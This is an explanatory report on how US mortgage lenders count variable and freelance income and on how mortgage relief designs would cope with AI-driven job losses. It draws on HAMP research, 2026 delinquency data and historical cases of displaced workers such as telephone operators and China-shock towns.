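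The main federal law doesn't set these ceilings. Since 2014 the ability-to-repay rule has required lenders to check, using records such as payslips, tax returns or bank statements, that a borrower can afford the loan. Lenders get legal protection if the loan is a "qualified mortgage", and since October 2022 the main test for that status has been the loan's price. A lender is safe from ability-to-repay claims if the loan's annual rate is less than 1.5 percentage points above the average for prime borrowers. Between 1.5 and 2.25 points, the borrower can still challenge the loan in court.

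Most of the detailed rules come from the FHA and from Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-controlled companies that buy mortgages from lenders. A lender that ignores these rules has trouble selling or insuring the loan. Fannie Mae's *General Income Information* (2026) requires income to be stable, documented and reasonably expected to continue. If the income has an end date, it must last at least three years from the date of the loan. Two years of wage insurance would not count. A three-year guaranteed income would count only if the borrower took out the mortgage just as the payments began.

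### The same $60,000, counted differently

Suppose four people have each earned $120,000 over the past two years, an average of $60,000 a year. Lenders would count their monthly income like this:

| Work | Year before last | Last year | Fannie Mae | FHA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salaried job | $60,000 | $60,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Contract work, rising | $50,000 | $70,000 | Usually $5,000 | $5,000 |
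| Hourly job, falling | $70,000 | $50,000 | $4,167 if pay has levelled off, possibly $0 if not | $5,000 |
| Contract work, falling | $70,000 | $50,000 | Depends on the lender's analysis | $4,167, with a manual review |

The salaried worker has the easiest time getting a mortgage. Fannie Mae's *Base Income* (2026) requires no minimum history for a fixed salary, and the lender need not check that the job will last without a reason to doubt it. Monthly swings in the contractors' income matter little because lenders use annual tax returns, but whether the annual totals are rising or falling matters a great deal.

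Under Fannie Mae's *General Income Information* (2024), lenders average variable pay if it is steady or rising, use the current lower amount if it fell and then stabilized, and may be unable to count it if it is still falling. The calculation still depends on the trend under the 2026 rules.

HUD's *Mortgagee Letter 2022-09* (2022) restates the FHA's standard rules, which treat the two people with falling pay differently. For an hourly worker whose hours vary, the lender averages the past two years, so it counts $10,000 a year that this worker no longer earns. For a contractor, the lender uses the two-year average or the latest year, whichever is lower. A fall of more than 20% also requires a manual review, and the contractor's income fell 29%.

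With a 45% debt-to-income limit, a $360 monthly student loan payment and a 7% mortgage rate, a borrower with an income of $5,000 a month can borrow up to about $284,000. With an income of $4,167 a month, the limit is about $228,000.

Contractors also have to subtract their costs. A driver who takes $60,000 in fares and spends $12,000 on fuel and repairs has a qualifying income of $48,000, enough for a mortgage of about $216,000. Claiming every possible expense lowers the driver's tax bill but also the amount they can borrow.

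Student loans affect the ratio too. According to Fannie Mae's *Top Trending Selling FAQs* (2026), lenders can use the borrower's actual payment, even if an income-linked plan has reduced it to zero. A borrower earning $60,000 a year pays $250 a month under RAP, which would raise the salaried worker's limit from $284,000 to about $301,000. If the loan is in deferment or forbearance, the lender can instead count 1% of the balance, which on a $40,000 debt is $400, more than the fixed payment.

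### Changing jobs or starting a business

Fannie Mae generally wants borrowers to have been self-employed for two years, according to its *Underwriting Factors and Documentation for a Self-Employed Borrower* (2023). It accepts less if the latest tax return shows a full 12 months of income from the business and the borrower previously earned at least as much in a similar field or occupation. A software developer who loses a job and starts freelancing could qualify after a full tax year, but one who opens a bakery would usually have to wait two years.

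The FHA is wary of similar changes among employees. After a gap of six months or more, a borrower needs six months in the current line of work and a two-year work history before the gap. A borrower who has changed lines of work must show either relevant training or continually rising pay or benefits. A claims adjuster who retrained as an electrician could meet that requirement with course transcripts, but one who took a lower-paid job in a shop probably could not.

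Several rules became easier in 2026. For applications from June 1, Fannie Mae's *Selling Guide Announcement (SEL-2026-02)* (2026) made these changes compulsory for lenders:

- Employees with varying hours need a 12-month history of that pay and one annual wage statement instead of two.
- Lenders can multiply the worker's average hours over at least 12 months by the current hourly rate, so a recent rise in the rate counts in full.
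- A recent gap between jobs can exceed 30 days if the current job seems likely to last.

Freddie Mac's *Guide Bulletin 2026-7* (2026) helps borrowers who have been self-employed for less than two years but have two years' combined experience in the same or a similar occupation. Lenders previously had to use the lower of the borrower's new income and old pay. Someone who left a $50,000 job and now makes $70,000 freelancing may be able to count the full $70,000. The change does not help people who earn less from freelancing than they did in their old job, and automation is more likely to leave people in that position.

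The ability-to-repay rule may also change. An executive order published in the Federal Register, *Promoting Access to Mortgage Credit* (2026), asked the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau to consider lighter requirements for banks with assets under $100 billion. One option is wider legal protection for banks on mortgages they keep instead of selling. The bureau asked for public comments in July, according to Cooley's *CFPB Seeks Input on Potential Reforms to Mortgage Disclosure Rules, Rescission Rights* (2026). A bank that keeps a loan has a good reason to check that the borrower can repay, but wider protection would make it harder for borrowers to sue when the bank misjudges this.

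### What lenders worry about

In late 2024 Fannie Mae surveyed senior executives at 176 lenders for *Fluctuating Income Sources for Mortgage Lending* (2025). Of the lenders that dealt directly with borrowers, 83% found income from platforms such as Uber and DoorDash difficult to use in approving a mortgage, down from 95% in a similar 2018 survey, and 71% found employees' variable pay difficult to use. Only 10% of lenders said that borrowers who used platform income usually got most or all of their income from it.

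When asked for their two biggest concerns about platform income, 68% of lenders chose the history and stability requirements and 12% chose the risk of default. The low figure for default is weak evidence that platform workers are safe borrowers, because lenders sell many of their loans, and the buyer or insurer bears most of the loss when a borrower defaults. Lenders worry more that the buyer will find a fault in the paperwork and make them take the loan back, and some respondents mentioned this fear.

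### Proving income without a payslip

Self-employed people who can't qualify under these rules often turn to bank-statement loans. The lender adds up 12 or 24 months of deposits and commonly assumes that half of the money paid into a business account goes to expenses. For a contractor with deposits of $10,000 a month, the lender would count $5,000 as income, even if deductions reduced the income on their tax return to $3,500 a month.

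Bank-statement loans usually have higher interest rates, often by around a percentage point. On $300,000 over 30 years, a rate of 8% instead of 7% adds $205 a month. All loans outside the qualified mortgage rules made up roughly 5% of new mortgages in 2024, and bank-statement loans were only some of those. The default record of bank-statement loans is hard to judge because most date from the past decade, when house prices mostly rose and a borrower in trouble could usually sell. Late payments on them jumped in the spring of 2020, when many self-employed people lost income.

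The danger is a return to the years before 2008, when many lenders accepted whatever income a borrower wrote down. An applicant for one of these "no-documentation" or "low-documentation" loans could earn $60,000 and claim $84,000, and a broker paid for each completed loan had no reason to object. Wei Jiang, Ashlyn Nelson and Edward Vytlacil studied one large bank's mortgages from 2004 to 2008 and concluded that borrowers with low-documentation loans had falsified information, especially when brokers arranged the loans.

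Cash-flow underwriting requires as much proof as conventional underwriting, but of a different kind. With the applicant's permission, the lender receives account records directly from the bank, so the applicant cannot simply type in a larger number. The records also include information missing from a tax return, such as rent payments, overdrafts and the balance left after a bad month. If two contractors each earn $60,000, but one has $12,000 in savings and the other has $300, the first can keep paying a mortgage for much longer when work dries up.

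Fannie Mae's automated system can already use data from an applicant's bank accounts. If it doesn't approve an application at first, a 12-month report on the applicant's accounts may produce a better result. For people without a credit score, a satisfactory cash-flow assessment can replace other evidence that they pay their bills. A 2019 test by the research group FinRegLab, using data from six non-bank lenders, found that account data helped predict repayment and added information beyond credit scores. The test covered consumer and small-business loans, so the finding may not fully apply to 30-year mortgages.

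In account data, too, a loan from a relative or a transfer from another account can look like income unless the lender checks it. Even when a borrower has a year of healthy deposits, the lender can still approve too large a loan.

Rent records help people who have paid reliably but borrowed little. When Fannie Mae began counting rent payments in 2021, it found that doing so would have changed the result for 17% of a sample of applicants who had not recently owned a home and whom its system had not approved. Newer credit scores such as VantageScore 4.0 can also include rent, but only if someone reports it to the credit bureaus, which many landlords don't do. In July 2025 the regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac said it would let lenders use VantageScore 4.0. A good record of paying rent and other bills doesn't make up for too little income.

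### If automation threatens the occupation

All these methods rely on past income. Two years of steady pay is good evidence about next year's pay if the job continues to exist, but much weaker evidence if the employer is about to replace the department with software.

Under the current rules, lenders examine this risk more closely for contractors than for employees. Fannie Mae tells lenders to consider the demand for a self-employed person's product or service, and in many cases to estimate the business's long-term earnings from what they know of the industry. A freelance translator could therefore face questions about AI. A salaried translator usually would not, even though an employer can end that job at short notice. The lender would need a reason to doubt that the salary will continue, and it is unclear whether a public announcement of job cuts, such as Procter & Gamble's, would be enough.

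Lenders could try to correct this by scoring occupations for their exposure to AI and charging riskier borrowers more. Suppose 2% of borrowers lose their jobs each year, a fifth of those default, and the lender loses 30% of the loan each time. The expected loss is 2% × 20% × 30%, or 0.12% of the loan a year. For an occupation with three times the risk of job loss, the expected loss would be 0.36%. Charging for the difference would add 0.24 percentage points to the interest rate, or about $49 a month on a $300,000 mortgage. If mass layoffs also pushed down local house prices and the lender lost 50% on each default, the extra charge would be about $98 a month.

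These numbers are invented, but they suggest that even a large rise in risk would justify charging the borrower more far more often than refusing the loan. Knowing the risk is harder. Measures of exposure usually estimate how many of an occupation's tasks AI could do, not how many people will lose their jobs. Displacement so far has been too small to produce much data on defaults by occupation, so a score introduced now would mostly be a forecast.

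Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac don't vary their charges by occupation, so safer borrowers in effect help insure riskier ones. If private banks started offering nurses and plumbers cheaper mortgages, people in the jobs most exposed to automation would gradually make up a larger share of borrowers in the government-backed system. This would be another case of adverse selection, and taxpayers would carry much of the risk.

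Ignoring the risk can also hurt borrowers, since someone who buys at the top of their budget and is laid off a year later may lose both the house and the deposit. Lenders would do better to ask for larger savings than to refuse the loan. Six months of payments on the example mortgage come to about $12,000, and lenders could easily check for it using account data. The requirement would still exclude some people who could have kept up their payments.

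### Fair-lending limits

Federal law doesn't prohibit lenders from considering an applicant's occupation. But the Equal Credit Opportunity Act bars them from discriminating based on race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status, age or receipt of public assistance, and they can't use a job title as a cover for doing so. They also can't reject income just because it comes from a government benefit, though they can consider how long the benefit will last.

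An occupation score could still unintentionally harm some groups more than others. More than nine in ten American secretaries and administrative assistants are women, so a penalty for that work would fall mostly on them. The bureau's rules under the Act used to include an "effects test" for neutral policies that harm a protected group, but the bureau removed it effective July 21, 2026, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). Opponents have asked a federal court in Washington to strike down the new rule, according to NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* (2026).

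Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* (2026) warns that lenders could still face claims over unintended effects under the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages, and under many states' laws. A lender facing such a claim would have to justify its score, which would be difficult without default records by occupation. The Fair Housing Act doesn't cover age, so if a score mainly hurt applicants in their fifties, state law would probably be their best way to challenge its effects.

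Lenders must also tell rejected applicants the specific main reasons. If an AI-exposure score caused the refusal, the lender could not just vaguely cite its internal standards, and the applicant would have a chance to show that their own job was safer than the score implied.

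## Mortgage payments that adjust when income falls

The payment on a standard American mortgage doesn't change with the borrower's income, so the example borrower still owes $1,996 a month after the pay cut. A lender can agree to reduce the payment, or the contract can provide for automatic reductions. Which kind of relief works depends on why people stop paying.

### Why borrowers default

Economists have three explanations for mortgage default. In a strategic default, the homeowner could pay but walks away because they are "underwater", meaning they owe more than the house is worth. In a cash-flow default, a lost job, an illness or a divorce leaves the homeowner short of money. In a double-trigger default, the homeowner is both underwater and short of money, because a homeowner who can't pay but isn't underwater can usually sell.

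Bank records miss many of the events that leave people short of money, so when they show no fall in income, a researcher may mistake a default for a strategic choice to stop paying. To address this, Ganong and Noel (2023), in *Why Do Borrowers Default on Mortgages?*, also examined people who defaulted although their homes were worth more than their loans. Those people had no reason to walk away, so their records show how defaults caused by lack of money appear in the data, including any measurement errors. By this comparison, negative equity alone caused 6% of defaults among underwater borrowers, bad events alone caused 70%, and the combination caused the other 24%.

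*Liquidity vs. Wealth in Household Debt Obligations* (Ganong and Noel, 2018) tested two kinds of mortgage relief, reducing what borrowers owed and reducing only what they paid each month. After the 2008 crash, the federal Home Affordable Modification Program (HAMP) paid lenders to rewrite the mortgages of struggling borrowers. Officials disagreed about which kind of relief to offer, and the programme's rules happened to make it possible to test each.

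For underwater applicants, the servicer (the company that collects payments for the loan's owner) used a government formula to estimate whether investors would do better with or without forgiving some of the principal. The chance of forgiveness jumped by 41 percentage points once the estimate showed that investors would do better with it. Borrowers just above and just below that cutoff got the same payment cut for the first five years. Those just above it had about $30,000 more forgiven but defaulted just as often. Even at the most favourable end of the margin of error, the government spent $556,000 for each foreclosure it prevented. Borrowers' own spending rose by only about a third of a cent per dollar forgiven.

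The other test came from HAMP's eligibility rule, which excluded people whose housing payment was already below 31% of their income. Lenders offered them private deals instead, which cut the monthly payment by 18 percentage points more than HAMP did for people just above the line. Most of the cut came from maturity extension, or lengthening the loan's term, so the long-run value of the debt barely changed. The default rate among people offered private deals was 6 percentage points lower than the 32% among people just above the line. Each 1% cut in the payment reduced the default rate by about 1%.

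Ganong and Noel calculate that lenders and taxpayers could have delivered HAMP's typical payment cut for $63,000 less per loan, or prevented about 240,000 more defaults for the same money.

These results strongly support cutting payments before forgiving debt, though less clearly for borrowers whose pay has fallen permanently. Most borrowers who received forgiveness still owed more than their homes were worth, so they couldn't sell without finding extra cash. Forgiving enough debt for them to sell might have helped those who could no longer afford their homes at any plausible payment, but the study can't show whether it would have.

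### What the example borrower could get

The table shows three ways to reduce the mortgage payment if the borrower takes the $48,000 job soon after buying the house. The last column assumes the borrower also moves the student loan to RAP, which cuts the loan payment from $360 to $160.

| Mortgage terms | Monthly payment | Cut | Mortgage and fixed student loan, share of gross pay | Mortgage and RAP, share of gross pay |
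|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full payment | $1,996 | None | 59% | 54% |
| New 40-year term | $1,864 | 7% | 56% | 51% |
| Interest only | $1,750 | 12% | 53% | 48% |
| Capped at 31% of new pay | $1,240 | 38% | 40% | 35% |

The new 40-year term saves $132 a month and the interest-only payment saves $246, but the borrower needs to save about $1,010 a month to bring the payment back to 34% of income. Either option would help someone through a few bad months, but neither comes close to making up for a permanent 43% pay cut. The 40-year term would also add about $176,000 to what the borrower pays over the life of the loan.

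Both forms of relief are weak because the interest rate is high. At 7%, interest makes up 88% of the first payment, so postponing the principal lowers the payment very little. On a 3% mortgage, which many Americans took out in 2020 and 2021, an interest-only payment would be 41% lower than the full one. Relief also increases as a loan ages. If the borrower had been paying the 7% loan for ten years, a new 40-year term would save $396 a month.

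If Ganong and Noel's estimate held here, the default rate in a group of similar borrowers would fall from 32% to about 30% with the longer term, 28% with interest-only payments and 20% with the cap. This extrapolates far beyond their result, particularly for the cap.

HAMP also aimed to bring housing payments down to 31% of income, although it counted property tax and insurance in the payment. With the cap and RAP together, the borrower is almost back to the old share. But $1,240 doesn't even cover the interest, which leaves $510 a month unpaid. If the cap lasted two years and the lender added the shortfall to the loan, the debt would grow to about $313,000. The payment would then come back at roughly $2,130, more than before. (A cap of this kind would also take 31 cents of each extra dollar the borrower earned.)

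At 7%, a monthly payment of $1,240 supports a 30-year mortgage of about $186,000. If the pay cut is permanent, the borrower will probably have to sell the house eventually, and a temporary cap is best used to let them plan the sale and avoid foreclosure.

### The pandemic pause

In March 2020 Congress let anyone with a federally backed mortgage pause payments for up to 180 days, and then for 180 more. Borrowers had to ask, but they didn't have to prove hardship, and loans that were up to date before the pause stayed that way on credit reports. The share of all mortgages in forbearance peaked at about 8.5% in June 2020 and fell to 5.5% by December.

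Having to request a pause in mortgage payments put some people off, even though the request was simple. The Urban Institute, a think tank, estimated that in September 2020 about 400,000 borrowers were behind on their payments although they could have paused them. In a Philadelphia Fed survey a few months later, 17% of homeowners who hadn't used forbearance may have needed it but didn't understand how to apply or how it would affect their payments and credit records.

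According to the Mortgage Bankers Association, a lenders' trade group, about three in ten borrowers who left forbearance up to the spring of 2022 had their missed payments moved to the end of the loan. A little under a fifth had kept paying throughout, so they had used forbearance as insurance. About one in six had missed payments and left with no plan for catching up.

Few of the paused loans ended in foreclosure, and McBride (2026), in *Q3 NY Fed Report*, finds that foreclosures remain below their pre-pandemic level. But two conditions helped a great deal. Most of the income losses were temporary (unemployment fell from 14.7% in April 2020 to 6.2% by February 2021), and house prices rose roughly 40% between early 2020 and mid-2022.

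Suppose the example borrower's house was worth $330,000 when a one-year pause in payments began. When the pause ends, the debt including missed payments is about $321,000. If the house has gained 40%, the borrower can sell it and keep about $141,000 before costs. If it has lost 15%, a sale leaves the borrower about $40,000 short. After the same pause, a borrower whose job never came back can repay the loan by selling only in the first case. If AI destroyed many well-paid jobs in one city, house prices there would more likely fall than rise.

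Forbearance may also have delayed some delinquencies. New York Fed economists write in *Where Are Mortgage Delinquencies Rising the Most?* (Liberty Street Economics, 2026) that stimulus payments and forbearance had pushed delinquencies artificially low. It is hard to know how many of the people who fell behind after 2022 would have done so earlier without forbearance.

### Relief written into the contract

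Renegotiating mortgages one by one during a crisis is slow. Officials hoped HAMP would help 3 to 4 million homeowners, but only a little over 1 million got permanent modifications, partly because servicers were understaffed or unwilling to modify loans. Several economists have therefore designed mortgages that adjust without negotiation.

*Structuring Mortgages for Macroeconomic Stability* (Campbell, Clara and Cocco, 2020) starts with an adjustable-rate mortgage, whose rate follows short-term interest rates, and adds an option for any borrower to pay only the interest during a recession. When the recession ends, principal payments resume and the loan runs for longer. For the example borrower, a recession that took the rate from 7% to 4% would cut the payment from $1,996 to $1,432, and the option would cut it further to $1,000, so most of the relief comes from the lower rate.

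They tested the option in a model of households that face recessions, falling house prices and occasional large drops in pay. Some households kept repaying principal because they wanted less debt. Others used the option, and defaults in recessions fell. Some of those defaults happened in the next expansion instead, because borrowers came out of the recession owing more. Lenders received less cash in recessions but lost fewer loans, so the option slightly reduced the premium they charged. This lower premium is surprising, and it depends on the model's assumptions that house prices don't respond to defaults and that there is no inflation.

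In *Mortgage Design in an Equilibrium Model of the Housing Market*, Guren, Krishnamurthy and McQuade (2019) modeled a housing market in which defaults push down house prices and lower prices cause more defaults. They simulated a crisis like that of 2007 to 2009 twice, once with only fixed-rate mortgages and once with only adjustable-rate ones. With adjustable rates, 23% fewer households defaulted, house prices fell 2.24 percentage points less and consumption fell 0.79 points less.

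An adjustable rate is dangerous if inflation pushes up interest rates while incomes are falling. Guren and colleagues therefore prefer a fixed-rate mortgage that the borrower can convert once to an adjustable rate. They compared it with a fixed-rate mortgage that lets underwater borrowers refinance at the current fixed rate. Both cost the lender about the same when the crisis hit, but the convertible loan reduced the fall in house prices and consumption by six times as much, and defaults by three times as much. Short-term rates drop further than long-term ones in a crisis, so the convertible loan saves borrowers money while they are out of work, whereas refinancing spreads the savings over decades. This is consistent with what Ganong and Noel found in HAMP.

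Outside a crisis, switching from fixed to adjustable rates was worth only 0.12% of consumption to households in the model. Guren and colleagues explain that most of the risk people face is individual, and a mortgage that follows interest rates doesn't protect against it.

Other designs tie payments to house prices. The economists Atif Mian and Amir Sufi proposed a "shared-responsibility mortgage" in their 2014 book *House of Debt*. If an index of local house prices fell by 20%, the example borrower's payment would also fall by 20%, to $1,597, and it would rise again as prices recovered. In return, the lender would get 5% of any gain when the borrower sold or refinanced. But when prices fall, lenders lose income on many loans at once. According to Guren and colleagues, Greenwald, Landvoigt and Van Nieuwerburgh studied similar mortgages tied to national house prices. They found that in a deep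 recession, the damage to banks outweighed the benefit to households.

The simplest idea is to pause payments automatically. A group of housing economists proposed in 2021 that households earning less than their area's median should get three months of forbearance whenever local unemployment rises half a percentage point above its low for the past year. Servicers would notify borrowers a month ahead that no payment was due, and anyone who wanted to keep paying could opt out. Borrowers would no longer miss out because they never asked for forbearance, as happened in the pandemic. The example borrower could postpone $5,988 in payments if $84,000 was below the local median.

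### Would the triggers notice a lost occupation?

Each of these designs relies on a signal that something has gone wrong. Suppose again that 500,000 people in one occupation lose their jobs while the rest of the economy does well, so national unemployment rises by only about 0.3 percentage points.

| Design | Signal | Would it help? |
|---|---|---|
| Adjustable or convertible mortgage | Lower short-term interest rates | Probably not |
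| Recession interest-only option | A recession | No |
| Shared-responsibility mortgage | Falling local house prices | Only where the occupation supports the local housing market |
| Automatic three-month pause | Rising local unemployment | In some towns, briefly |
| Option to defer payments | The borrower's own choice | Yes, up to a limit |
| Payment capped at a share of income | The borrower's own pay | Yes |

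Interest rates are the least suitable signal for adjusting payments. The central bank cuts rates when the whole economy is weak, but rapid automation could well come with strong investment and high rates. The average 30-year mortgage rate rose from 6.43% in early July 2026 to more than 7% by late November, according to *Map shows states where foreclosures are rising fastest* (Carbonaro, 2026). Short-term rates needn't follow, but if the example borrower's adjustable rate had risen from 7% to 8%, the payment would have gone up by $205 a month during a job search.

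Local unemployment works better as a trigger when job losses are concentrated. In a metropolitan area with 500,000 workers, 2,500 more unemployed people would start the automatic pause, and one insurer closing its claims centre could be enough. Laying off customer service staff who work from home across forty states would barely raise unemployment in any one area. Local unemployment figures are also noisy, and the proposal suggests that a threshold of 0.75 points might be safer, but that would miss more of these layoffs. Even if the pause did start, it would end after three months, while the borrower's pay could be low for years.

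Local house prices react slowly to job losses, and in a growing city they may not react at all. By the time they fell enough to reduce the payment much, a displaced worker would probably have missed several payments.

The last option is to adjust payments based on signals from the household itself. In the model of Guren and colleagues, a mortgage that let borrowers defer payments whenever they needed to kept house prices and consumption higher in a crisis than the convertible loan did. But it led to more defaults, because people who knew they could defer had borrowed more and saved less beforehand. The model leaves out adverse selection, so it probably overstates the benefits of this design.

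A successful claim for unemployment benefits might be the best compromise. A layoff is hard to fake, the state already checks it, and the example borrower would qualify in the first weeks. The Hardest Hit Fund, which the US Treasury created in 2010, similarly paid mortgage servicers on behalf of homeowners who had lost a job or income. Stephanie Moulton, a public policy researcher, and colleagues found that it sharply reduced foreclosures, with a net benefit of $2 billion on nearly $7 billion of assistance. However, relying on benefit claims would exclude most contractors, and the example borrower's claim would end when they took the $48,000 job. Adjusting payments in the years after that would require a measure of pay.

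### The Citrini scenario and the actual figures

In February 2026 the investment research firm Citrini Research published *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, a scenario rather than a forecast, written as a memo from June 2028. In it, AI replaces large numbers of well-paid office workers and unemployment passes 10%. People with excellent credit scores then begin to miss payments on prime mortgages, which were sound when lenders made them.

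The mechanism is plausible. If most defaults come from a loss of cash, a good credit score offers little protection once the borrower loses their salary. The example borrower is the kind of person the scenario describes. Lenders have also concentrated on borrowers with good scores. McBride reports from New York Fed data that a significant majority of recent mortgages went to people with scores above 760.

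So far, though, the trouble is elsewhere. The MBA's figures for the third quarter of 2026 (McBride 2026, *MBA*) separate conventional loans, which have no government insurance and include most prime mortgages, from loans that the FHA insures or the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) guarantees.

| Type of loan | At least one payment late | Change over a year | Change in share 90 days late or in foreclosure |
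|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 2.73% | +0.11 points | +0.13 points |
| FHA | 11.74% | +0.96 points | +1.97 points |
| VA | 5.00% | +0.50 points | +0.60 points |
| All | 4.42% | +0.43 points | +0.51 points |

FHA borrowers, who typically have lower credit scores, account for most of the deterioration. The share of FHA loans in foreclosure, 1.89%, is the highest since early 2017. The MBA's economist partly blames slow wage growth, rising debts and the end of pandemic-era relief rules, and notes that the overall rate usually follows unemployment.

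The scenario also doesn't fit where mortgages are late. Carbonaro reports that 8.35% of mortgages were late in Mississippi, the highest rate in the country. In Washington and California, where a collapse in software jobs would presumably show up early, the rates were 2.68% and 2.83%, among the lowest.

The most recent breakdown by area income is from the end of 2025. New York Fed economists sorted ZIP codes into four groups by income and measured the share of mortgage debt that became at least 90 days late over a year. In the poorest group, this share had risen from about 0.5% in 2021 to nearly 3%, while in the richest it remained low. Job losses seem to matter. In the counties where unemployment had increased the most, the share rose by nearly 0.6 percentage points in a year, compared with about 0.2 points where unemployment was flat or falling. The link with falling house prices was weaker.

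Higher-quality loans show faint signs of strain. Finkelstein (2026), in *Conforming short-term delinquencies spike in second quarter*, reports that the share of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac loans 30 to 59 days late rose by 0.13 percentage points in the second quarter. But the late rate on conventional loans as a whole rose by only 0.01 percentage points in the third quarter, so the earlier rise hasn't become a trend.

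None of this rules out a scenario set in 2028. Missed mortgage payments also lag layoffs, since a well-paid worker with severance pay and savings may keep paying for a year after losing a job. The first evidence of the scenario would probably be a rise in 30-day delinquencies on conventional loans in expensive suburbs, which has not appeared yet.

### Who takes the loss

When a borrower stops paying for good, the type of loan determines who loses money.

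| Type of loan | Takes the first loss | Stands behind them |
|---|---|---|
| Loan that a bank keeps | The bank's shareholders | The deposit insurance fund, if the bank fails |
| Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac loan | A private mortgage insurer if the deposit was under 20%, and some investors who have agreed to share the risk | The two companies, then the US Treasury |
| FHA loan | The FHA's insurance fund, which borrowers' premiums pay for | Taxpayers |
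| Loan in a private bond | Holders of the riskiest slices | Holders of the safer slices |

Most American mortgages have some form of federal guarantee, so taxpayers would bear part of the losses from a large wave of defaults. Americans owed $13.2 trillion on their mortgages at the end of 2025. If loans worth 5% of that ended in foreclosure and lenders or guarantors lost 30% of the balance, the loss would be about $200 billion. The economist Deborah Lucas estimated that supporting Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac and the FHA after 2008 cost taxpayers around $370 billion.

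A pause in payments can cause trouble for servicers even if every borrower eventually pays, because they generally have to pay investors each month whether or not borrowers have paid. If a servicer has 10,000 loans like the example borrower's and 8.5% are in forbearance, it has to cover about $1.7 million a month. At a typical fee of 0.25% of the balance a year, its monthly income from all 10,000 loans is only about $625,000.

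*The Financing of Debt Relief* (2026) describes how Ginnie Mae, the federal agency that guarantees bonds made up of FHA and VA loans, handled paused payments in 2020. In April it offered to lend the missing money, at a fixed interest rate, to servicers that had exhausted their other options. In June it made it harder for servicers to profit from relief. Servicers can buy a paused loan out of its bond and resell it in a new one once the borrower is paying again. The new rule made them wait until the borrower had made six on-time payments in a row and at least 210 days had passed since the borrower was last behind. After mortgage rates more than doubled in 2022, most of these loans lost resale value anyway. Servicers therefore have less reason to help borrowers when rates are high, as they are now.

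The generous version of relief would hold the example borrower's payment at $1,240 permanently, which the lender could do by cutting the interest rate to about 3.9% and extending the term to 40 years. Discounted at 7%, those payments are worth about $200,000 today, so the lender gives up about $100,000 on a $300,000 loan. A foreclosure that lost 30% would cost it $90,000, so the lender does better to foreclose even if it is certain that the borrower would otherwise default, unless house prices have fallen so far that foreclosure would cost more than the relief. A public agency could buy the loan and accept the loss, much as one refinanced failing mortgages in the 1930s, but it would pay about $100,000 to keep one household in a house it can't afford on its new income.

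## What earlier job losses and rescue programmes showed

Workers across whole occupations and industries have lost their jobs before. Governments have responded with retraining, early retirement and cash, and in the 1930s with a public agency that took over failing mortgages. The results varied widely, and much of the difference came from whether displaced workers had other work to go to.

### Telephone operators

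In 1920 operators connected most American telephone calls by hand, plugging wires into a switchboard. About 4% of young, white, American-born women with jobs did this work. Over the next 20 years AT&T, the dominant telephone company, installed mechanical switches that let callers dial for themselves. Preparing each exchange took two or three years, but the switchover took a few minutes.

Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, studied about 2,800 small and medium-sized cities, 261 of which had switched to dial telephones by 1940. In those 261 cities, the number of telephone operators aged 16 to 25 fell by 50% to 80% immediately after the switch.

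The researchers then used online family trees to follow women who were already operators through marriage and changes of surname. They compared these women with similar working women nearby and with operators in cities that had not switched. By the next census, ten years later, operators from cities that had switched were about 4 percentage points less likely to have a job. Among those who had been over 25, the gap was about 7 points. Those who still worked were in occupations that paid roughly 5% less.

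That is far smaller than the 25% loss among displaced workers in Pennsylvania, but it probably understates the harm. The census did not record pay until 1940, so the study assigns each woman the typical pay for her occupation and misses anyone who earned less. It also misses the first few years. A government survey of 78 displaced operators found 51 in work a year later, 18 of them with the telephone company, but many had been unemployed in between and earned less.

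Young women who came of age after the switch did better. They were as likely to work as earlier cohorts, although the margin of error just includes a fall as large as the loss of operator jobs. More of them took jobs in restaurants or as typists and secretaries. Most of the growth in secretarial work came in local industries that had not employed secretaries before. The youngest women moved mainly into restaurant work, and their typical pay fell by about 2%.

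A collapse in hiring in one occupation need not leave a generation out of work, which gives some hope to graduates who now find fewer openings in software or customer service. But machines were not replacing typists at the same time as telephone operators, whereas AI could affect several kinds of office work at once. In the cities that the Great Depression hit hardest, young women's employment did fall after machines replaced the operators.

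### Towns that lost factories to Chinese imports

Competition from Chinese imports hit whole towns, because furniture and textile factories clustered together. *On the Persistence of the China Shock* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2021) compared local labour markets in the United States that were more and less exposed to this competition. The surge in imports levelled off around 2010, but employment and income per head in the more exposed areas were still lower in 2019. For every 100 factory jobs lost, the number of people in work fell by about 86, so other industries absorbed few of the workers. Only immigrants and people aged 25 to 39 moved away in noticeable numbers.

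Public transfers replaced little of the lost income. Autor and colleagues compared areas at the 25th and 75th percentiles of exposure. By 2019, income per head, including transfers, had grown about 1.8 percentage points less in the more exposed area, although transfers had grown 2 to 3 points more there. Transfers made up about an eighth of Americans' income in 2000, so the extra growth was worth 0.2% to 0.3% of income. By this rough arithmetic, transfers replaced between a tenth and a sixth of the loss.

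Most of the extra money came through Social Security and Medicare, which people generally get by retiring or by being too ill to work. Spending on programmes for poor households barely changed. Medicare pays for health care, so it would not help anyone pay a mortgage.

Areas with more college graduates recovered much better. People left, the share of remaining residents in work eventually rose, and the income gap had almost closed by 2016. In areas with fewer graduates, people stayed and employment fell by more than the number of factory jobs lost. This pattern is encouraging for a software developer in a large city but worrying for a claims adjuster in a town with one big insurer. However, graduates could move because employers elsewhere wanted them, and AI may reduce demand for graduates in many places at once.

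The study compares areas with one another, so it can't show the national effect on jobs. Cheaper imports benefited everyone, but even with a generous estimate of that benefit, areas with about 6% of the US population ended up worse off.

### Trade Adjustment Assistance

Trade Adjustment Assistance was supposed to help these workers. Besides its small wage insurance scheme, it paid for retraining and for longer unemployment benefits during the course. Workers, their union or their employer first had to petition the Labor Department. If an investigator agreed that trade had caused the layoffs, each worker then had to apply.

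Most workers who lost their jobs to imports never got help this way. According to Equitable Growth's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026), the programme helped the minority it reached more than researchers once thought, but its value was sharply limited because it didn't reach the rest. Brookings' *On the persistence of the China shock* quotes Autor and colleagues as calling the programme's effect on income per head in exposed areas "vanishingly small".

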